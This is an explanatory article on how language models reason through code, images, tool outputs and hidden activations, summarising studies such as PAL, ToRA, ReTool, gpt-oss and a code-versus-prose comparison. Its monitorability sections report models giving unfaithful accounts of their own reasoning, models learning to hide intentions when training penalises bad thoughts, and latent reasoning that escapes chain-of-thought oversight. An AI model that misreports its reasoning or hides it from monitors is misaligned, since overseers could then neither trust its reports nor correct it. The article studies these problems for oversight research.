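# Code, images and tool outputs as media for AI reasoning

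## What does it mean for a model to reason outside natural language?

A model reasons outside natural language when it carries a partial result from one step to the next in something other than prose. Large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive, solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. For some years those steps were nearly always ordinary sentences. While working on a problem, current models also write short programs for other software to run, crop or draw pictures and take in the result, and keep partial results in files. Researchers have built models that carry out some intermediate steps without writing anything down.

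### Tokens, context and tools

A model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text (a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a few digits) from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, neural networks that process tokens through a stack of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes how they work. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each token's position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and after the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs through the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers inside the network along the way are called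 activations.

The context window is the text that a model can take in at once, including the user's question, any documents, and everything the model has written so far. Text in the window stays available at every later step until it drops out, and then the model can't use it unless something puts it back.

Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why it helps. Inside a forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. If a late layer produces a result that an early layer needs for the next step, the model can pass it back only by writing a token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at some point, and the text works as memory. Reasoning models are models trained to write long chains of thought before answering,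 largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Often the reward depends only on the final answer (outcome-only reinforcement learning), so nothing in the training checks whether the intermediate steps are sound, or even readable.

A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of Python. Software around the model, not the model itself, detects the request, runs the search or code, and pastes the result into the context window for the model to read. This result is called the tool output.

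A model needs an extra component to take in images. Usually, software cuts the image into small square patches, and an encoder network turns the patches into vectors of the same length as those that represent text tokens. These vectors join the text vectors in the sequence, and the model's layers process them in much the same way, but they match no entry in the vocabulary, so they can't be read as text. In the older approach, the image goes in once, at the start, and every later step is text. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, call this "thinking about images". They contrast it with "thinking with images", where the model edits or generates images partway through its reasoning and reads them before it answers.

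### One multiplication, four ways

A reasoning medium is whatever carries intermediate results between steps. It can be prose, the network's own activations, or an external medium, meaning something outside the network that a person can log and inspect, such as code, images or tool outputs. Multi-step computation in the activations, with no readable record, is latent reasoning. A two-digit multiplication is enough to show the difference, and *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses 47 × 36 as its example.

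To multiply 47 by 36 in prose, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 1,692. Anyone who can multiply can check each line, but the model can make a mistake on any of them because the network has to compute each product itself.

47 × 36 is an easy problem. Balter and colleagues measure difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits, which gives this problem a score of 16. Most of the models they tested fell to 50% accuracy at scores between 50 and 75. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100, and its accuracy began to fall only near 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also produced at least ten times as much output as the other models, as one would expect if it relied on written steps to calculate, though the experiment did not separate written from silent computation.

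As a program, the same calculation could look like this:

```python
tens = 47 * 30   # thirty 47s
ones = 47 * 6    # six 47s
print(tens + ones)
```

A Python interpreter, the outside program that runs Python code, returns 1692. In practice a model would more likely write `print(47 * 36)` and leave even the splitting to the interpreter. Either way, the model calculates none of the products itself and reads the answer in the tool output.

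As a picture, the problem becomes a rectangle 47 units wide and 36 high. Cutting the width into 40 and 7, and the height into 30 and 6, leaves four smaller rectangles whose areas are the partial products:

| | 40 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,200 | 210 |
| 6 | 240 | 42 |

The four areas add up to 1,692. A grid like this makes it hard to forget a part, which is a mistake models do make. When Balter and colleagues trained two open models to follow particular multiplication methods, the wrong answers included 20 omitted partial products and no dropped carries. But something still has to calculate the areas and add them, and a picture that shows only the question doesn't help with that. Balter and colleagues also posed their problems as images, and models that read the digits correctly more than 99% of the time still multiplied badly once the numbers got long.

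When the model works silently, it writes 1692 with no steps, and researchers only partly understand how it gets there. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examines three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. The same representation also plays some part in multiplication. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, and the successful ones encoded the carry as an angle on a ring. A model got 89% of products exactly right when the digits had spaces between them, but only 1% when they didn't.

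Training matters just as much. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two models trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The first had ordinary fine-tuning and could not do it. The second saw written steps early in training, which were then gradually removed, and it learned to do the steps internally with perfect accuracy. A footnote in the paper adds that commercial models that multiply well may be calling tools. Someone who sees only the answer "1692" cannot tell which of the four ways produced it.

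Researchers can partly inspect reasoning that a model does not write out. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but a technique that links patterns of activation to words the model is disposed to say later detected "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven". According to the full paper, the technique is imperfect. It finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Unlike reading prose, it also requires access to the model's internals.

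Some architectures deliberately make the silent part longer. In ordinary generation, the model picks a token, and the next step starts from that token's vector. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) defines latent reasoning as skipping the token and feeding the model's hidden state, the vector from the previous step, straight back in. (Recurrent depth, which passes activations through the same layers several times, is a related method.) The attraction of latent reasoning is bandwidth. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that a vector of continuous numbers can carry far more. This argument is about capacity and doesn't establish how much of it a trained model uses.

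### Is code a language?

Code does not fit neatly into this division. A model writes a program one token at a time, with the same network and vocabulary it uses for prose. The program's names and comments are ordinary English words, such as the name `tens` and the comment "thirty 47s". Code is therefore linguistic, though it lies outside *natural* language. Even that boundary is blurry, since "47 × 30 = 1,410" is formal notation whether it appears in a script or in a sentence.

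A programming language differs from natural language mainly in having a formal grammar and an interpreter that applies it. The interpreter rejects a malformed program and gives a well-formed one the same meaning however a person reads it. Because the interpreter skips comments, nothing forces them to agree with the code. Changing "thirty 47s" to "sixty 47s" in a comment would mislead a person skimming the comments, but the program would still print 1692.

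Su and colleagues describe generated code as a "transparent, verifiable record" of the model's thought process. The code does record the operations, but not why the model chose 47 × 36 rather than 47 × 63, because that choice was made in the prose before the program or in the activations.

### The plan and its executor

The medium in which a model writes a plan is different from the executor, which carries the plan out. For example, a model without an interpreter can write the three lines above and then predict what they would print. In that case the medium is code, but the executor is still the network.

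*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example of a model that planned a calculation well but carried it out poorly. The model, which had about 10.6 million parameters, learned to multiply by splitting both numbers and listing the partial products. For 983 × 43, it correctly wrote the problem as (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and went on to the products, where its single-digit facts and zero-counting were generally reliable. It then had to add the whole list in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269, even though it could add two numbers almost perfectly. Multi-digit multiplication had scored 0.0% in two earlier training runs, and the paper attributes this mainly to the final addition step.

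In program-aided reasoning, the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, so the interpreter takes over the step that failed here. It will correctly compute 47 × 63 as 2961, but it won't fix a bad plan.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a record of reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 (gibberish, or a language other than the user's) to 4. A confused or mistaken argument can still get the top score if a person can follow it. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the steps someone would need to reach the same answer. They had an AI grader apply both scales to correct answers on hard problems from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Every average score was above 95%.

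Faithfulness is how accurately the record reflects what produced the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this means that information relevant to the answer should pass through the written steps rather than go directly from the prompt to the answer.

A legible account of a model's reasoning can be unfaithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation was not strictly a chain of thought, but the paper also describes cases closer to one. When asked to compute the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote as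 though it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in the activations. When it computed the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step, the square root of 64.

The text alone can't show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. A common approach is an intervention test, in which researchers alter one part of the record and measure how the answer changes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes what rival views predict. If reasoning lives mainly in the written text, editing the text should affect answers most. If it lives mainly in hidden states, the model should often commit to an answer before the text states it, and editing those states should change the reasoning even where the text is partial or missing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examines the timing directly by comparing when an answer becomes detectable in the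 activations with when it appears in the text.

Monitorability is how well a reader of the record can tell whether the model is misbehaving, and it depends on the reader. Emmons and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switches to Chinese for a user who wrote in another language. This makes the record less legible to the user, but it doesn't make misbehavior harder to detect for a monitor that reads Chinese.

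Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyse code for security holes. They then suppressed the direction in its activations that they had linked to the step of identifying a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence, though borderline (p = 0.051), that the stated step corresponds to something that matters inside the model. Next they gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury graded 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. It unanimously passed an analysis claiming that embedded null characters caused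 a buffer overflow, which cannot happen because the string functions involved all stop at the same null character. Monitoring failed because the jury was not competent enough at the task; two human graders with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well.

In a contrasting case, Li and colleagues told the model that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly judged whether the model was swayed in each of the 22 test cases, while seven attempts to locate a compact mechanism inside the model failed. But a rule that checked only the final answer also got all 22 right, so the monitor's score is no evidence that the reasoning text was faithful, or even useful.

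### What overseers built for readable steps

Process supervision trains or checks a model by judging its steps as well as its final answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads the steps and flags anything suspicious. Both methods were designed with readable text in mind. Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring because models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to, and because hard tasks take long series of steps, which in a transformer have to pass through the chain of thought.

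The argument that a model must write out its reasoning in words weakens once it can carry out the steps elsewhere. A Python loop may run a million steps but leave only three lines of code and one number in the context window, though an overseer can still log those steps and run them again. Oversight is harder when a model feeds vectors back into itself in place of tokens, because information then returns from the top of the network to the bottom without passing through any text. Korbak and colleagues warn that models built this way may never have to put a step into words.

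## How do models reason by writing and running code?

Researchers began in 2022 by having a model write one program per problem for an interpreter to run. In 2023 they had models switch between prose and code, and by 2025 they were using reinforcement learning to teach models when to write a program. Some models now run code partway through reasoning that their users never see.

### The digit sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰

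Suppose someone asks a model to add up the digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. A model working in prose first has to find those digits. It could start from 2 and double it 999 times, or it could work out 2⁵⁰⁰ and square that. The squaring scores roughly 80,000 on the difficulty measure that Balter and colleagues use for multiplication, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy began to fall near 360. The model would then have to do 301 additions. If it gets each one right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake, it has about a 5% chance of getting them all right. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument with 50 additions at 90% accuracy each, which leaves less than a 1% chance of a correct result.

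With an interpreter, the model can state its plan in a sentence: compute the power exactly, turn it into text, and add up the characters as digits. The program takes one line:

```python
print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**1000)))
```

The interpreter returns 1366, and the model gives that as the answer.

A log of all this contains the plan, the program and the number 1366, but not the 302 digits or the 301 additions, because the program never printed them. Anyone can see them by running the line again with an extra `print`, since this particular program gives the same result every time. A reader also can't tell from the log whether the model needed the interpreter. The question is a popular programming exercise, so 1366 may well have appeared in the model's training data, and the log would look the same if the program only confirmed what the model could already produce.

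A program can also run without errors and compute the wrong thing. People often write powers with a caret, but in Python the caret compares two numbers bit by bit (exclusive or), so `2^1000` equals 1002. A program meant to sum the digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would then print 3 instead of 1366. A reader could catch the mistake on paper, because a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The remainder for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 7, which matches 1366 but not 3.

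### One program per problem

Two groups published this method in November 2022. *PAL* (Program-Aided Language Models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a large amount of code, without training it further. The prompt placed a few solved problems, usually three to six, before each new question. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, every solved problem includes its working and its answer. *PAL* rewrote the working as Python and left out the answer, since the interpreter would supply it. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23 as `money_initial`, multiplies the number of bagels by their price, and subtracts the total from 23.

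Codex then wrote a program in the same style for the new question. An interpreter ran the finished program once, and the result became the final answer without being passed back to the model.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PAL solved 72.0%. Codex solved 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought and 19.7% with no intermediate steps. PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model, solved 56.9% with a chain of thought. (Gao and colleagues also had Codex write the Python and work out the result without an interpreter, and most of the gain disappeared.)

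PAL's lead of six points over the same model's chain of thought is modest, but the arithmetic in GSM8K is easy, with about half of its numbers between 0 and 8. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL fell only to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 chains of thought they compared across the two versions of a question, the wording was almost identical, which suggests that the model still used the right method but made arithmetic errors. Such errors don't explain PAL's drop of almost 11 points, because an interpreter adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. Either the model wrote worse programs, or some of the altered questions caused problems of their own.

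The example Gao and colleagues use to introduce PAL contains a mistake in the plan. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. The chain of thought in their figure subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them and gets 62, when the answer is 74. The model calculated 200 − 132 − 6 correctly, so Python would also have returned 62 for that expression.

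The model also makes every judgment that the program relies on but doesn't check. In one of PAL's tasks, the model reads a list of furniture and food and answers a question such as how many vegetables there are. The program stores each vegetable with its quantity, and the interpreter adds the quantities. PAL got 96.7% of these counting problems right, compared with 73.0% for chain of thought. But the model still decides that a cabbage is a vegetable and a fridge isn't, and running the program doesn't test that decision.

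Ordinary words matter even inside the programs, although an interpreter treats `money_initial` and `a` the same way. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive names in their examples with single letters, the solve rate fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%. The model apparently uses the names to keep track of what each number stands for.

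Program of Thoughts, which Chen and colleagues published the same month, works almost the same way and scored almost the same on GSM8K (71.6%). Across eight datasets, it beat chain of thought by about 12 points on average. The largest gains came on questions about company finances, where numbers can be in the millions. On FinQA, one such dataset, it raised Codex's score from 40.4% to 64.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a calculator that corrects the arithmetic in a written chain of thought. It raised Codex's GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the calculator is applied afterwards, which leaves many calculations uncorrected. Unlike a calculator, a program can also repeat a step fifty times or use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve an equation.

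When Chen and colleagues gave the model an instruction but no solved examples, it sometimes reasoned in comments instead of in executable code. They discouraged this by making the model slightly less likely to produce `#`, the character that starts a Python comment. This improved accuracy a good deal, but it also removed a place where the model might have explained its reasoning to a reader.

### Prose, program, output, and back to prose

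If a program runs only once, at the end, the model can't use the result. Some of the multiple-choice problems in Chen and colleagues' tests required the model to do so. In one, the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the answer options are clock times. For this dataset, the researchers gave the program's result back to the model and let it finish in prose (2.05 hours is 2 hours and 3 minutes, so the trains meet at 1:03 p.m.). Gao and colleagues had also mentioned running a program piece by piece and returning each result to the model, but they used a single run for simplicity.

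Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, made the return trip a standard part of the format. Their model works in a loop:

1. It writes some prose, *r*. If the prose contains a final answer in a box, the loop ends.
2. Otherwise it writes a program, *a*.
3. An interpreter runs the program, and the output, *o*, joins the end of the text. An error message counts as output too.
4. The model reads everything so far and goes back to the first step.

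The full record is then *r₁ a₁ o₁ r₂ a₂ o₂ … rₙ*, where the last piece of prose, *rₙ*, contains the answer. Gou and colleagues allowed at most three program runs per problem.

The difference between PAL and ToRA matters when a program fails. For example, a one-line Python program might add up the digits of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ by first converting the number to text. The number has 6,021 digits, and current versions of Python don't, by default, convert whole numbers of more than 4,300 digits to text, so the program stops with an error. In PAL's design, the attempt would end there. In ToRA's loop, the model reads the error message, which names the setting that raises the limit, and can write a second program that changes that setting.

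To teach open models this format, Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. They kept about 16,000 solutions that reached the right answer without tool errors, and trained Meta's LLaMA-2 and Code Llama models to imitate them. The models learned to write the prose and programs and to respond to the interpreter's output, but they were not trained to predict that output. In a second round, the researchers sampled 64 new attempts at each question, kept the valid ones, and had a 34-billion-parameter model rewrite the failed ones from partway through. This second round raised scores on MATH by about 4 points.

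The resulting 34-billion-parameter model solved 50.8% of MATH. GPT-4 solved 42.5% in prose and 51.8% by writing programs in PAL's style.

Gou and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 separately on prose, programs, and a mix of the two, with the same amount of data from MATH. The mix beat prose alone by 29.0 points and programs alone by 6.7. With GPT-4, which they only prompted, the margins were 19.1 and 9.8. Most of LLaMA-2's improvement over prose therefore came from using programs, while only about half of GPT-4's did, and the rest came from adding prose to the programs. The added prose helped far more in some subjects than in others. In precalculus, removing it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.6% to 15.8%.

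Repeated correction can't explain much of the gain, because the models averaged only 1.02 program runs per problem. ToRA mostly planned in prose, ran one program and wrote up the answer.

Gou and colleagues sorted 100 failures on MATH by hand. They attributed 38 to faulty reasoning and 21 to misread diagrams, which the dataset describes in code, so the model had to picture them from text. Another 28 came from problems with tools, including 18 in which the program still had a syntax or runtime error after several attempts. In 5 cases the answer was correct but the automatic grader had marked it wrong.

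### Learning when to call the interpreter

A model that learns by imitation picks up the habits in its examples and may misuse the interpreter on problems that look different. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, used reinforcement learning instead, so the model could try different ways of using code and keep those that led to right answers. The main model trained this way was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

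Before reinforcement learning began, the ReTool researchers gave the model instructions and examples for using the interpreter. They collected written solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model replace the hand calculations with code and its output wherever code would help. They threw out any solution whose final answer had become wrong, and trained the model on the rest for two passes. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), which uses ReTool as a baseline, retrained it on 2,000 of these examples. The accompanying prompt tells the model that it can "selectively write executable Python code".

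In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempted problems with a live interpreter. Whenever it closed a block of code, generation paused while a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) executed the block. The result or error message went into the text between two tags, and the model continued. At the end of each attempt, a simple rule set the reward *R* by comparing the model's answer *â* with the correct answer *a*:

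- *R(a, â)* = 1 if the two are equivalent
- *R(a, â)* = −1 otherwise

Feng and colleagues deliberately gave the model no reward for writing code, or for writing code that ran, to avoid reward hacking (where a model learns to collect the reward without doing the task well) and to encourage varied approaches. They updated the model with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, with a limit on the strength of each update. As in ToRA, they excluded the interpreter's output from the training loss.

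They tested the model on the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and averaged over 32 runs.

| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Interpreter at test time | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | no | 26.7% | – |
| Text-only reinforcement learning, 1,080 steps | no | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Code examples only | yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Code examples, then 400 steps of reinforcement learning | yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |

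The gap between 40.0% and 67.0% that Feng and colleagues emphasize mixes two effects, because the two models differed both in how they were trained and in whether they had an interpreter during the test. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, since both models could run code. In that comparison, reinforcement learning added 26 points on the 2024 exam, or about eight problems, and 15 points on the 2025 exam. When the researchers started from a stronger model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they reached 72.5% and 54.3% on the two exams.

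Over the 400 steps, the model came to write programs about five times as long and to start them earlier in its responses. The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, at least partly because code replaced longer calculations. By the end, nearly 98% of responses contained code. Feng and colleagues describe the model as learning when to use the interpreter. But it used the interpreter on almost every problem, so it learned little about when to do without it, though it may have learned where in a solution to put the code.

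Feng and colleagues also report that the model corrected its own code. While working on a problem about making change with coins, it ran a program that called an undefined function, `greedy`, and the interpreter returned an error. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and fixed the program. The researchers point out that nothing in their training data explicitly taught this. However, this is a single transcript, and the large amounts of code the model was trained on presumably included many debugging sessions, so reinforcement learning may have drawn out a skill the model already had.

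Another of their examples shows that code is especially good for exhaustive search. The problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever you change any one of its digits to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked in prose and chose 5624. Afterwards it wrote a program and found the correct answer, 5694. Feng and colleagues use the case to illustrate how easily long written calculations go wrong, but 5624 does have the required property (1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7) and is wrong only because a larger number has it too. The program tried first digits from 9 downwards and stopped at the first match, so it could not miss a larger one. Such a search takes a few lines of Python, but in prose it is long enough that a model may stop early.

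### Code inside hidden reasoning

OpenAI has published the message format of its gpt-oss models, which shows in detail how a reasoning model can run code in the middle of a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for its closed reasoning model o3. The gpt-oss weights are free to download, so anyone who runs the models can see everything they write.

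The models label each message with a channel. The `analysis` channel carries the chain of thought, `commentary` carries calls to developer-supplied functions, and `final` carries the answer for the user. The models can also use two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python notebook that keeps its variables between calls. According to OpenAI's guide to the format, calls to these tools normally go in the `analysis` channel, though they sometimes appear in `commentary`. The Python code a model runs is therefore usually part of its private reasoning.

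To find the digit sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the model would typically write its plan in `analysis` and then send the one-line program to the Python tool in the same channel. The tool would return 1366 in a separate message. The model could then reason further or run more code before stating the answer in `final`. A user of a chat application built on the model might see only that last message.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show users the raw chain of thought, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, as in ChatGPT, where a second model reviews the reasoning and keeps harmful content out of what the user sees. Someone who reads only the summary can't rerun any program the model wrote unless the summary includes it.

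The format also has rules about which earlier messages the model sees again. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that while the model is still working towards an answer, the surrounding software has to return its earlier reasoning along with each tool call and output. After the final answer, the software should drop all `analysis` messages before the next turn, but it can keep function calls in `commentary`. Taken literally, this removes any Python that the model ran in the `analysis` channel, so an operator who wants a complete record needs to save messages as the model produces them.

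OpenAI put no direct optimization pressure on either model's chain of thought. Its earlier research had found that when training penalized "bad thoughts", models could learn to hide their intentions and still misbehave. Reinforcement learning that rewards good results still applies indirect pressure, because it favours whatever reasoning and code led to those results.

### Scores with tools and without

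Developers sometimes test a model on the same benchmark with and without tools. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025, at three settings that control how long the model reasons. The results for the larger model include scores on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and Codeforces (competitive programming, scored with a chess-style rating). In each cell, the score without tools comes first.

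| gpt-oss-120b | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (%) | 50.4 → 72.9 | 80.0 → 91.6 | 92.5 → 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 67.1 → 68.1 | 73.1 → 73.5 | 80.1 → 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 5.2 → 9.1 | 8.6 → 11.3 | 14.9 → 19.0 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1595 → 1653 | 2205 → 2365 | 2463 → 2622 |

On the AIME, tools added 22.5 points when the model reasoned briefly and 5.4 when it reasoned at length. Long written reasoning seems to substitute for some use of an interpreter. But when the model reasoned at length without tools, it was only 7.5 points short of a perfect score, and tools made up most of that gap, so the exam may have been too easy to show a larger benefit.

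With an interpreter, ReTool's main model scored 67.0% on AIME 2024. Four months later, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, scored 92.1% on the same exam at high reasoning effort with no tools. It averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem, over three times the length of ReTool's responses. The two models were trained very differently, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how much an interpreter helps, but gpt-oss-20b's score does show that a strong enough model can solve this kind of problem in prose if it writes enough.

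Tools made almost no difference to the larger model on GPQA Diamond. In one case, at low effort, gpt-oss-20b's Codeforces rating was lower with a terminal (1251) than without one (1366). On Humanity's Last Exam at high effort, the larger model scored 4.1 points higher with tools, and the smaller model scored 6.4 points higher, rising from 10.9% to 17.3%. OpenAI doesn't specify which tools the models had for that exam. Since it trained them to search the web as well as to run Python, some of the improvement may come from looking up facts rather than running code.

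## Does the benefit come from the code or from running it?

When a model hands a program to Python, both the notation it reasons in and the executor that does the calculating change. Gao and colleagues found an early hint that the executor matters more: when they had Codex work out the results of its own programs, most of PAL's gain disappeared. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes on a much larger scale.

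### Prose, simulated code and executed code

Every model in their study answered every problem in three ways:

- Prose: the prompt forbids code, and the model reasons in words before it answers.
- Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, works through it in words and states the result.
- Executed code: a Python interpreter runs that same program, and its output is the answer.

Reasoning in prose and simulating code use different notation, but the model carries out every step in both. Simulated and executed code use the same program, so any difference in their results comes from whether the model or an interpreter runs it.

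The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and hard optimization problems, all with answers that software can check. Tong and colleagues ran each of 1,113 problems on six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral) with three random seeds, producing 20,034 sets of three answers.

Accuracy was 17.21% with prose, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. The paired difference between prose and simulated code was 0.15 percentage points (95% interval −0.30 to 0.61), so switching to code made no detectable difference when the model still did the calculation itself. Running the code raised accuracy by 31.47 points over simulating it (29.20 to 33.71).

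In 33.08% of cases only the Python run was right, and in 1.61% only the simulation was. Tong and colleagues relate these figures to the gap with a short formula. Let *C* be the event that the program returns the right answer when Python runs it, *e* the model's error rate when it simulates such a program, and *r* the rate at which the model gets the answer right although the program doesn't. Then

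gain from running the code = Pr(*C*) · *e* − Pr(not *C*) · *r*

With the study's figures, this is 0.488 × 0.677 − 0.512 × 0.031, or about 0.31. When a model had written a working program, it got the program's result wrong about two times in three (0.677). The second term is small because models seldom reached the right answer from a bad program. The 1.61% may overstate how often they did, since a model can ignore its program and answer straight from the question.

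### Which tasks produced the gap

Tong and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, *n*.

| Growth of the work | Problems | Prose (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (arithmetic) | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| log *n* | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| *n* | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| *n*² | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
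| *n* log *n*, *n*² log *n*, *n*³ | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NP-hard (no known fast method) | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

The NP-hard problems account for more than half of the overall gain. The interpreter had access to PuLP, a Python library for optimization problems. A program that calls a solver doesn't contain the solver's steps, so a model can't simulate it line by line. If many programs called solvers, part of the gain comes from the solvers and not only from the interpreter's reliability at following written steps.

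The zeros are odd because they include sorting and convex hulls (finding the outer boundary of a set of points), and these models can presumably write working programs for both. It seems more likely that the programs' output didn't match what the tasks required than that all ten tasks were too hard for every model. The zeros lower all three averages but can't explain the order of the averages.

All six models gained 23 to 37 points from execution. None was among the strongest models of 2026, so Tong and colleagues tested two stronger ones on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% in prose, 41.43% with simulated code and 54.01% with executed code, which is the same pattern with a much smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.73%, 73.42% and 77.54% in the same three conditions, so code notation alone appears to have added 21 points.

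The Opus percentages have very different denominators, though, apparently because they leave out responses that the researchers' software could not parse. They cover 330 prose answers but only 158 simulations and 138 executions. Opus got 174 problems right in prose, 116 by simulation and 107 by execution. These results are too incomplete to support or undermine the main finding. The main study doesn't have this problem because it compares the same cases throughout.

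Stronger models should also make fewer mistakes when they simulate a short program, which would narrow the gap on problems of a fixed size. In the main study, the gap widened as problems got harder, so larger problems might widen it again.

### Turning the code back into prose

Equal scores for prose and simulated code don't prove that the two contain the same information, since the prose might include a useful idea that the program leaves out. To test this, Tong and colleagues had models translate their programs into prose. They then posed each question again by itself, with the model's original prose reasoning, or with the translation. They used three models and 1,000 problems per model.

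Both kinds of prose raised accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Tong and colleagues conclude that the programs keep the information that matters for the answer. Their detailed figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this conclusion less clearly. The model scored 39.0% with the question alone, 56.5% with its original reasoning and 52.0% with the translation. In a smaller run, accuracy with the translation rose from 42.4% when the translator saw no worked examples to 50.0% when it saw five, compared with 55.7% for the original reasoning. Since examples helped, poor translation probably explains part of the shortfall, but the programs may also have left out some information.

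The paper includes a proof that, in a simple linear model, code can't do worse than prose. The proof assumes that prose contains everything in the code plus random variation in wording that has no bearing on the answer, so it won't persuade someone who suspects that prose carries extra ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the proof may fail when code omits something relevant.

### Lines that Python can't run

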